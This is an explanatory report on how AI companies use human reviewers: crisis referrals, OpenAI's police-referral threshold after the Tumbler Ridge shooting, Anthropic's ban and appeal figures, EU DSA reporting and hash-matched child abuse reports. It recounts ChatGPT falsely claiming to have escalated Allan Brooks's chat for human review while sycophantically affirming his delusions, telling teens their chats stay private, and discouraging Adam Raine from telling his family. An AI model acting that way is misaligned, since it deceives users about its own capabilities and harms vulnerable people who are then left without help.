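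Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought a teenager needed. ChatGPT makes these referrals without a human reviewer. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18 during the period. Both findings can be true, since ChatGPT can show the hotline more often and still miss many of the conversations that call for it.

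Common Sense Media has little reason to exaggerate these failures, since it receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. One of its directors, Robbie Torney, had praised the parental controls OpenAI announced in 2025 as a good starting point. Torney later said that ChatGPT tells teenagers it won't tell anybody about their conversations. If so, teenagers are getting false information, because OpenAI may alert a parent.

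### The review that Allan Brooks was promised

In May 2025, ChatGPT wrongly told Allan Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for human review. For nearly a month, it had encouraged his belief that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet's security and that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it was escalating the conversation. He asked whether this was true, and it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

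*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) showed that ChatGPT had made all of this up. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether other systems have flagged a conversation. Such a false promise is dangerous because it may stop someone from looking for help elsewhere. According to Adler, another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police that April, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

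Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered the transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered about him. He objected and asked the team to pass his report to the safety or legal staff. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes. He sent more evidence, including files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone who could change the product had read it. Adler accepts that many support staff are not equipped to handle a crisis and that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions. But a company with plenty of staff can still miss a warning if the people who receive it don't know where to send it.

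Software could have detected the problem earlier. Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Futurism reported that the classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" with him, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. OpenAI hasn't said whether it was using these classifiers on live conversations.

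Those percentages come from a single conversation, which Adler studied because it had gone badly. They don't show how often the same classifiers would flag ordinary conversations, and if they did so often, reviewers couldn't read every flag. A sensible version would probably count flags over a whole conversation and send only the extreme cases to a person. Another obstacle is that the process OpenAI described in April 2026 mainly targets users who break the rules or may hurt someone. In this conversation the dangerous behaviour came from the chatbot, so a reviewer asked only whether Brooks had violated a policy could have correctly dismissed the case without addressing the chatbot's behaviour.

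Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. This has become more important since Brooks's experience because ChatGPT now shows some users a real notice that OpenAI may contact someone they trust. That notice could make an invented claim about human review easier to believe.

### Which outcomes need a person

The table shows what people do at the moment ChatGPT or OpenAI acts. It leaves out the raters who helped train the model. The last column assumes that no reviewers are working and that OpenAI changes nothing else.

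| Outcome | Is a person needed? | What would happen without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or crisis line | Absent | The model would carry on as before |
| Warning | Optional | Automated warnings would continue |
| Ban | Optional. Software can close repeat violators' accounts, but in 2024 staff typically identified the violations | Most bans that rest on a reviewer's judgement would stop |
| Parental alert about distress | Required | Parents would hear nothing |
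| Trusted-contact alert | Required | ChatGPT would still urge the user to reach out, but the contact would hear nothing |
| Referral to police | Required | Threats would go unreported |
| Appeal | Required in 2024. OpenAI now says that it reviews appeals, without specifying who does so | Wrongly banned users would probably stay banned |

OpenAI requires a person to review a case before it tells anyone outside the company about a user's distress or a threat of violence. This is sensible because a false alert reveals something private and may bring police to a house where nobody is in danger. The process differs for known child abuse images, where hash matching can lead to a report that no employee has checked.

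OpenAI could send parental alerts without human review. Alerts would arrive faster, and reviewers would no longer wrongly stop any. But parents would get the false alarms that reviewers now filter out, and those who received several might start to ignore them. OpenAI hasn't published how many proposed alerts its reviewers reject, so outsiders can't estimate how serious this problem would be.

### Conversations that no reviewer can open

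Some conversations never reach a human reviewer, even when the software detects something alarming. Azure customers that, for example, handle highly confidential data can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft offers this only to businesses that are managed by its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Once it approves a customer, it stops storing that customer's prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, and its employees don't review them.

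Automated checks may continue for these customers. If the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. OpenAI's staff can't review the conversations either, even when the customer uses an OpenAI model, because Microsoft doesn't give OpenAI access to the prompts and answers.

This arrangement is close to the counterfactual test of dependence, because similar software runs with human reviewers for some customers and without them for others. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but it gives no figures. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because Microsoft vets the exempt customers and they may cause less trouble. A fairer test would be to run the automated checks alone on a sample of flagged cases from customers who still have human review,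 and count how often the reviewers decide differently.

Reviewers also have nothing to read under zero-retention agreements, which some AI companies offer to businesses. The provider doesn't store prompts or answers once the model has replied. A classifier can still block a message as it passes through, but any later human review is up to the business, if it keeps a copy.

Downloaded open-weight models are further out of reach of human review. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer never sees the conversation, so it can't flag a threat, close an account or alert a parent. If the warehouse worker ran such a model at home, the only protection would be the training it received before release, and a user with enough skill can train the refusals out.

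## Threats of violence and the decision to call the police

Staff who can read an alarming conversation still have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The company banned her and didn't call the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people.

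### From the flag to the shooting

*OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026) gives the company's account of what happened. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the attack. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

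The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported the argument inside the company. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to a summary of the Journal's report in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the decision not to refer the case to police. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention the dozen employees or any disagreement among them, so the account of their debate rests on the Journal's reporting.

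On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, attacked a school in the town. Eight people died and about 25 others were injured. Police found her dead at the scene, apparently by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the attack. Once the police had released her name, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and it told them about that too. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back had missed this account. O'Leary didn't say when Van Rootselaar opened it or what she used it for.

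The missed second account was a failure of detection. Reviewers can't investigate an account if the software neither flags it nor connects it to someone they have already banned. The software did flag the first account, and people read the messages in the same month that she wrote them. If a dozen employees really did discuss the case, another reviewer would probably have added little.

### Credible *and* imminent

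OpenAI's threshold for calling the police required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* misquoted this as "credible or imminent", which is an easy mistake but describes a much lower bar. Under the actual wording, a believable plan to attack a school next winter wouldn't qualify.

The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the danger in June 2025 was probably not imminent in the ordinary sense, and the managers may have applied the rule correctly. If so, the rule was at fault. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call, where someone may be standing outside a door with a gun. It suits chatbots less well because people may talk to one about violence long before they act.

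By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and adopted its more flexible criteria, which don't require a stated target, weapon and time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account if the company found it today.

That may be true, but everyone who reads those messages now knows what happened next. A fairer test would mix them with several hundred other flagged conversations about violence and give them all to reviewers who didn't know which was which. The new criteria would look very good if the reviewers referred the Tumbler Ridge account and five others, but not if they referred 300, because then they would have referred her mainly because they referred nearly everyone. O'Leary did not say how many other accounts the change would affect.

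The new criteria also keep the word "imminent". OpenAI now says these criteria would cover a user who attacked more than seven months later, so its reviewers must be reading the word quite loosely. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which threats count as imminent.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining the criteria "several months ago", which would put the work before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect in, say, November 2025, OpenAI already had records of a banned account that it would have reported to the police under the new criteria, and apparently nobody rechecked it. Rereading old bans takes staff time, so extra reviewers might have helped if someone had asked them to do it.

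### Fifteen to thirty referrals a year

In May 2026 the Journal published a second report, by Georgia Wells, on employees who had raised alarms about OpenAI's failures to alert the police. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff at one meeting pushed the company to refer more cases than the 15 to 30 it typically referred in a year. The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

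Thirty referrals a year, from a product that had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, is roughly one for every 27 million users. Even ten times as many would be fewer than one a day, so the work of contacting the police can't explain why the number was so low. Either few of the cases that staff investigated met the threshold, or the earlier steps sent them few serious cases. The dispute at the meeting suggests that the threshold was at least part of the reason, since staff evidently wanted to refer more cases.

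OpenAI's published figures on its dealings with the police don't include referrals, the cases that the company itself reports to them. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. The increase shows that the authorities are turning to OpenAI more often in emergencies, but not how often OpenAI contacts the police. In February O'Leary committed OpenAI to work with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Publishing a yearly count of referrals would be an easy first step.

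### Reasons to call and reasons to hold back

The employees who wanted more referrals could point out that a ban leaves a determined attacker free to carry on unseen, and that the police can combine evidence from different sources, while each company sees only what happens on its own service. Van Rootselaar, for example, had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall, and had joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos.

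However, people tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and most people who describe violence to it will never hurt anyone. Some are writing fiction, and others are angry or frightened by their own thoughts. A police visit can humiliate them or go badly wrong, especially if they are unwell. Fear of a visit could also keep users from talking about violent thoughts, just as it could keep suicidal users from talking about theirs.

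A small calculation shows where the two sides actually differ. Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, *s* the chance that a referral would prevent it, *L* the harm the attack would do, and *C* the harm of sending police to someone who would never have attacked. Referring the user does more good than harm if

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *sL*)

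Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken visit and that a referral would prevent one attack in five. Then *sL* is 200 times *C*, and the company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how low a reasonable threshold could be. Among users at that threshold, however, the police would visit 200 harmless people for every one who was going to attack.

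An investigator might accept that trade-off. A privacy lawyer could reply that *C* is too small, because it covers the person who gets the visit but not the users who hear about it and stop confiding in the chatbot. If those effects make *C* ten times larger, the threshold rises to about 5%. The threshold also rises if the police can rarely do much about someone who has committed no crime. With the original *C* and only one attack in 100 prevented, it would be about 9%.

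The disagreement is therefore largely about how much harm a mistaken referral does and how often a correct one prevents an attack. OpenAI could learn something about both by asking the police what happened after each referral. Even with good estimates, no reviewer can read a few days of messages and tell a 0.5% chance of an attack from a 5% chance. In practice the decision depends mostly on the written criteria, so it matters a great deal how OpenAI words them.

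### Who is allowed to make the call

In August 2025 OpenAI said that the small team reviewing threats to others could ban accounts, but said only that the company "may" refer a threat to the police. That fits the Journal's account of events in June, when employees who had read the messages had to persuade senior managers before anyone could call the police.

The problem in June may therefore have been who had the authority to decide. The Journal's account, as The Decoder summarised it, doesn't show whether the worried employees thought the case met the existing threshold or accepted that it fell short and wanted an exception. If they thought it met the threshold, managers overruled the people who knew the case best; if they wanted an exception, the threshold was the problem. More reviewers would not have helped either way, because they would have needed permission from the same managers.

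OpenAI could let any reviewer refer a case to the police without a manager's approval, but this would make mistaken referrals more likely when many people read the same conversation. Suppose that 12 people read a harmless user's messages and each has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting to call the police. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them calls is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Requiring two of them to agree would reduce it to about 12%. The difference would be smaller in practice, because reviewers read the same words and have the same training, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. Still, letting two trained reviewers refer a case together seems a reasonable compromise between leaving the decision to one worried employee and leaving it to management.

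### Signs of distress that nobody was looking for

Other warnings never reached a reviewer. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They found that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

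One of the first warnings came in March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. The *Times* eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

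Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that same March and took his own life in April. The model's behaviour was the first safeguard to fail. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its final messages. A larger review team would not have found him, because the software wasn't set up to detect conversations like his. Even a reviewer who came across the messages by chance would have had no authority to act, because OpenAI had no parental alerts yet and, as late as August, wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police.

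OpenAI has since started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but better detection of distress creates a staffing problem. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the company estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Spending five minutes a week on each of them would take nearly 47,000 hours a week, which would require about 1,170 full-time reviewers, not counting the time spent on users the software flagged by mistake. OpenAI has good reason to rely mainly on better replies for most of these users and to save human review for the few in the greatest danger.

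### Reading the chats too late

Reviewers can also fail because there are too few of them to handle the cases the software sends. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Hiring fixes a backlog more directly than it fixes other failures. If a threat waits in the queue for a week, the threshold and the reviewer's authority make no difference during that week. More staff would shorten the wait, and so would software that reliably put the most urgent cases first.

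Outsiders would need to know how long urgent cases wait for review, which matters more than the size of the review team. OpenAI's target for trusted-contact alerts is under an hour, but its April 2026 statement set no target for threats to other people. OpenAI could publish one and report how often it meets that target.

A shorter queue wouldn't have changed the June 2025 decision. A company can have both a backlog and a problem with how it makes such decisions, and hiring more reviewers would solve only the backlog.

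### Lawsuits and a duty to report

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities about the flagged account, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its referral rules, and Altman apologised publicly. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it later shared relevant chat data with the police. Prosecutors in Tampa have also quoted ChatGPT conversations in the charging documents of a man accused of two murders, who allegedly asked ChatGPT about putting a body in a dumpster.

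A conversation can be excellent evidence at a trial even if nobody could have used it to prevent the crime, so not every such case was a missed chance to save someone. A user who asks how to hide a body may already have killed, and a referral would then help the police make an arrest but come too late to save the victim. To judge OpenAI's part in the Florida cases, a court would want to know whether and when the software flagged the conversations, and whether a person read them in time.

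When OpenAI made its decision about Van Rootselaar, Canadian privacy law didn't generally require private companies to report illegal or troubling behaviour to the police (Global News, February 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national minimum threshold for reporting, and argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own when they face no apparent consequences for failing to meet it. Solomon said that several AI safety bills were in preparation, including an update to the privacy law, but gave no date for that update. In Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026), the minister said that Canadians expected AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", but this political demand created no legal duty.

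The position in the United States was similar in May 2026. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) describes chatbot companies as having no clear legal obligation to report planned violence. It contrasts them with social media platforms, citing Section 230. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because that federal law mainly protects platforms from liability for what their users post and doesn't require them to report threats.

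A legal duty would deal with the failures of threshold and authority, because the government would set the threshold and managers could no longer refuse to refer a case that met it. But a duty wouldn't help the software recognise a banned user's second account, and it would probably lengthen the review queue, because staff would have to examine more cases closely enough to satisfy the law.

The penalties would also need care, because if a company can be punished for missing a real threat but never for reporting a harmless user, its safest course is to report anyone doubtful. The lawsuits already give OpenAI this incentive, because the families in Tumbler Ridge know that the company had flagged the account, while someone the police visit by mistake may never learn that a chatbot company prompted the visit. Enough doubtful reports would move the overloaded queue from OpenAI to the police, who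 know less about how people talk to chatbots. A well-designed law would therefore require companies to publish how many users they refer, and require the police to tell them how many of those referrals were worth making.

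## What AI companies publish about bans, appeals and reviewers

AI companies disclose more about bans and appeals than about reports to the police. OpenAI doesn't publish how many users it reports. Anthropic has published two years of figures on bans and appeals, and a sudden rise in either could overload the people who review them.

### Eleven million bans in six months

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its Transparency Hub, a public page of safety figures (Anthropic, 2026). The total for the previous six months was 1.45 million, according to the page's January edition (Anthropic, 2026). Bans had earlier fallen from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, a figure Anthropic reported that August (Anthropic, 2025).

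| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The overturn rate is the share of appealed bans that the company reverses. The last two columns follow from Anthropic's rounded totals.

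Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before. But successful appeals rose about 25-fold, to about 42,000. At the previous overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans.

The obvious explanation for the higher overturn rate is that Anthropic's systems started banning more people by mistake. Anthropic could also have become more generous on appeal, or started banning people for something easy to disprove, such as living in a country where Claude isn't available. A backlog of appeals can't explain much of the increase. Even if Anthropic had decided all 52,000 appeals from late 2025 in the following half-year, along with the new ones, the overturn rate would still have been above 9%.

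Anthropic can ban users for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. The ban figures therefore count someone running a scam, someone planning an attack and someone who logged in from an unsupported country in the same way. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only the usage policy, so the first two rows of the table may not be fully comparable with the last two. The large jump came later, between two periods with the same description.

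The figures also count accounts rather than people. A spammer with a script can open thousands of accounts, so a few large spam operations could explain much of the rise. Anthropic breaks down its reports of child abuse material by how it found the material, but gives no similar breakdown for bans. Without one, people outside the company can't tell how much of the eightfold rise in bans reflects an increase in dangerous use of Claude.

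### What an overturned ban proves

The 42,000 reversals were about 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It is probably above 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

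Anthropic's overturn rate is low compared with those of social media and online shopping platforms. The European Commission reports that, since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop Shein, probably in part because a seller can often show that a product is legal. With a range that wide, a low rate alone is weak evidence of how accurate a company's bans are.

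A company can also be wrong when it rejects an appeal, so a rejection doesn't prove that the ban was right. EU users who lose a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body, and those bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 cases against the platform. The people who persist that far probably have unusually strong cases, so the platforms' other refusals would be wrong much less often.

### 2,200 appeals a day

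Anthropic doesn't say how many bans a person decided, or whether a person reads every appeal. In the first half of 2026 it received about 2,200 appeals a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, a figure used only for illustration, the appeals would have taken about 370 hours a day, enough work for about 64 full-time staff on 40-hour weeks. On the same assumption, appeals in the previous half-year would have needed about eight.

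Spending ten minutes on each of the original bans would have required about 1,800 full-time staff, so software almost certainly imposed most of the bans. People may have decided the difficult ones.

The demand for human work on appeals may therefore have grown eightfold in six months. Anthropic could have hired people, spent less time on each case or let software decide more of them. The published totals would look the same whichever it did, except that hurried reviewers might miss more wrongful bans and so lower the overturn rate.

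### What the EU makes companies report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to report some of the information missing from Anthropic's page. It applies to services that carry, store or help people find content. All but the smallest services must report on their moderation at least once a year. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months once the European Commission designates them as very large.

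Companies used to choose their own formats, which made their reports hard to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard spreadsheets for data from July 2025 onwards. Companies must publish them within two months of the end of each reporting period.

In the spreadsheet's table on automation, a company reports how many measures, such as removing a post or closing an account, were taken by software alone and how many were not, along with the software's accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, which can be very misleading when violations are rare. In the invented example of a million conversations with 100 violations, the classifier found 90 of the violations and wrongly flagged about 1,000 conversations. Its accuracy was 99.90%, lower than the 99.99% that a classifier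 would score if it never flagged anything.

In another table, companies report how many moderators they employ, how many they hire through contractors, and how many know each official EU language at B2 (upper-intermediate) level or above. These rows apply only to very large *platforms*, the legal category for services such as YouTube and Facebook, where users publish content for others to see. ChatGPT is now classed as a very large *search engine*, and Claude is in neither category because, according to Anthropic, its EU user numbers are well below the threshold.

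| Required figure | Claude | ChatGPT search | YouTube or Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Every six months | Every six months |
| Measures taken by software alone, and all others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, precision and recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automation and error figures by language | No | No | Yes |
| Moderators employed and contracted | No | No | Yes |
| Moderators by language | No | No | Yes |

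A company leaves a row blank if the requirement doesn't apply to it, and enters a zero if it applies but nothing happened. A blank in the staffing table therefore doesn't mean that the company has no moderators.

### The reports for 2025

OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT's search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. The company received no orders under the Digital Services Act that year from EU governments to remove content or provide information.

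In the spreadsheet, OpenAI records a warning as a suspension of service, so a user who was warned but kept full access appears in the same category as one who was locked out. OpenAI also counts every action separately. If it removes a chatbot from the catalogue and closes its creator's account, the report shows two actions for one violation. If most of the entries were warnings, the totals would greatly exaggerate how many people lost access.

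In its earlier report, for 2024, OpenAI addressed accuracy mainly by saying that its new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on the area under the precision-recall curve. This is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier finds violations without flagging innocent content, across all possible thresholds. A 42% improvement could be a rise from 0.5 to 0.71 or from 0.6 to about 0.85. The percentage shows progress, but readers can't use it to work out how often the software was wrong at the threshold OpenAI used.

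Reviewers also get cases from user reports. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In September 2025 its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. They then submitted 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's form for EU users, and 19 got no response. Someone at OpenAI may have read those reports without replying. Still, the test shows a weakness in the EU's figures, which include the median time a company takes to act on a report. If a company calculates that time only from the reports it acts on, it can look very quick while ignoring most of the reports it receives.

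Anthropic's report covers May to December 2025 and a narrower set of activities. Anthropic says that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but its overview doesn't list them. The measures it reports include instructing its outside search provider to block web addresses that contain illegal material. Anthropic also says that the standard templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The complaint is reasonable, because the EU designed its rules around content that users share, and most conversations with a chatbot are private. For the same reason, a ban over a threat in a private chat may not appear in the EU figures, so they shouldn't be combined with the totals on the Transparency Hub.

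Neither company gives an error rate or the number of its reviewers in the document that introduces its 2025 data. They had no duty to count their reviewers because neither ran a very large platform.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, the first time it had classified an AI chatbot that way, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chatbot can answer from the model alone or search the web first.

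OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the stricter rules. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, while the trade news site PPC Land (2026) puts it at the end of December 2026. OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses, including those to minors, users' mental well-being and public security, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon.

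The service is growing quickly while these rules take effect. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2026. If OpenAI counted users the same way both times, the number rose by about half in roughly a year. A half-yearly report could show whether the number of reviewers had grown as fast.

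OpenAI's designation as a search engine probably won't lead it to publish figures on its moderation staff, because the staffing rows in the reporting template don't apply to search engines, and the European Commission says its broader guidance on moderation teams isn't binding. OpenAI will have to publish error figures for its software, but it already had to do that once a year, so the designation mainly makes those figures more frequent.

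The results of appeals may be missing too. Maynard points out that Google Search, which is in the same legal category, reported 17.8 million complaints for the second half of 2025 but did not disclose how many succeeded. This may be because several of the template's rows on complaints apply only to platforms. Like Google, OpenAI could publish neither its number of reviewers nor its overturn rate.

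It is also unclear whether the new duties cover the whole chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not private messages. They also see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess even if only search is the designated service. The Commission can investigate related systems too, so it may be able to ask how OpenAI reviews threats in private chats even if the half-yearly figures cover only search. OpenAI included ordinary chat in its 2025 report, so leaving it out of the next one would make its reporting less complete.

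The risk assessments and audits could be more useful than the spreadsheets. An auditor checking whether OpenAI's measures against violence work would have good reason to ask what the reviewers do and how often they are right. OpenAI must publish the audit and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the auditor's report, though the first may be more than a year away. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study whether such measures are adequate. They could ask for reviewers' decisions on a sample of flagged chats, with personal details removed.

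### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and X all publish reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), but mainly about older products. The European Commission lists reports for Google's search engine, shopping service, maps, app store and YouTube; Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp Channels; and X. It lists no separate report for Gemini, Meta AI or Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers services the EU has designated as very large, as its title suggests.

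These companies' staffing figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people review their chatbots' conversations. A count of Facebook moderators doesn't show how many people read conversations with Meta AI, and the same team may do both. Social media companies do at least have to count their moderators, and TikTok's reports give enough detail to follow staffing and automation over several years.

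A chatbot that is part of a designated platform faces some scrutiny. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems, according to PPC Land. An investigation can produce much more detail than a standard table, but regulators open one only when they already suspect a problem.

### How an outsider could measure what reviewers add

Even a complete set of EU figures wouldn't show how much a company depends on its reviewers, because the spreadsheets don't record how often a person changes what the software would have done. Suppose that software proposes a decision on each flagged account and that its proposal would stand if nobody checked it. Then

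errors prevented = *n* × (*c* − *m*)

where *n* is the number of cases that people review, *c* is the share in which they correct a mistake by the software, and *m* is the share in which they overrule a correct decision.

Two companies could both report 100,000 measures that weren't fully automated, even if human review prevented a net 8,000 errors at one and none at the other. This would happen if reviewers at the first corrected the software in 10% of cases and wrongly overruled it in 2%, while reviewers at the second approved whatever the software proposed.

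A company could estimate *c* and *m* by having experienced staff judge a random sample of these cases again, without seeing the software's or the first reviewer's decision. It would need to publish the results separately for each kind of harm, because catching one real threat that the software would have dismissed may matter more than reversing 8,000 mistaken spam bans.

Outsiders would also need to know how many flags nobody reads, and whether those flags lapse or lead to automatic bans. For urgent cases, the longest waits for review matter more than the typical wait. A company could truthfully report a median wait of 30 minutes even if one threat in 20 went unreviewed for a week.

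Violations that the software never flagged are the hardest to count. At the base rate in the invented example, a company would have to examine about a million random conversations to find 100. A language model could do the first pass and send anything doubtful to people, but it might miss the same violations as the classifier it was checking, so people would also need to read some of the conversations it labeled harmless.

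A company could publish most of these numbers without identifying any user. It would have a better reason to withhold its recall for particular kinds of threat, because an attacker could use those figures to choose the methods that the software catches least often. It could give the figures to an independent auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusions.

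## Child abuse reports that no employee has viewed

OpenAI publishes figures for its reports of child sexual abuse, but not for its referrals to the police. US law requires companies to report abuse they know about, and software can produce such a report without any employee opening the file. Google was already doing this in 2015, so court records show what can happen when police receive a report nobody has checked.

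### From an upload to the police

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a chatbot. Software computes the photograph's hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and compares it with a list of hashes from known abuse images. If there is a match, the company may have an employee open the photograph to check it, or may skip that step. The company then sends a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that acts as the clearing house. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to the police there. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, 77% of them about users outside the United States.

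Hash matching needs little human judgement because people have already judged the material. NCMEC's analysts view an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Software can then recognise later copies. This saves a lot of viewing, since fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. People also have good reason not to look again, because each viewing revictimises the child and seeing a lot of this material can harm investigators' mental health (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

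A hash match can still be wrong. People crop and compress images, so companies often use hashes that change only slightly when the picture does, and treat two hashes as a match if they are close enough. Loosening that threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures. Anyone who opened the file would usually notice a false match at once.

### Images that nobody has seen before

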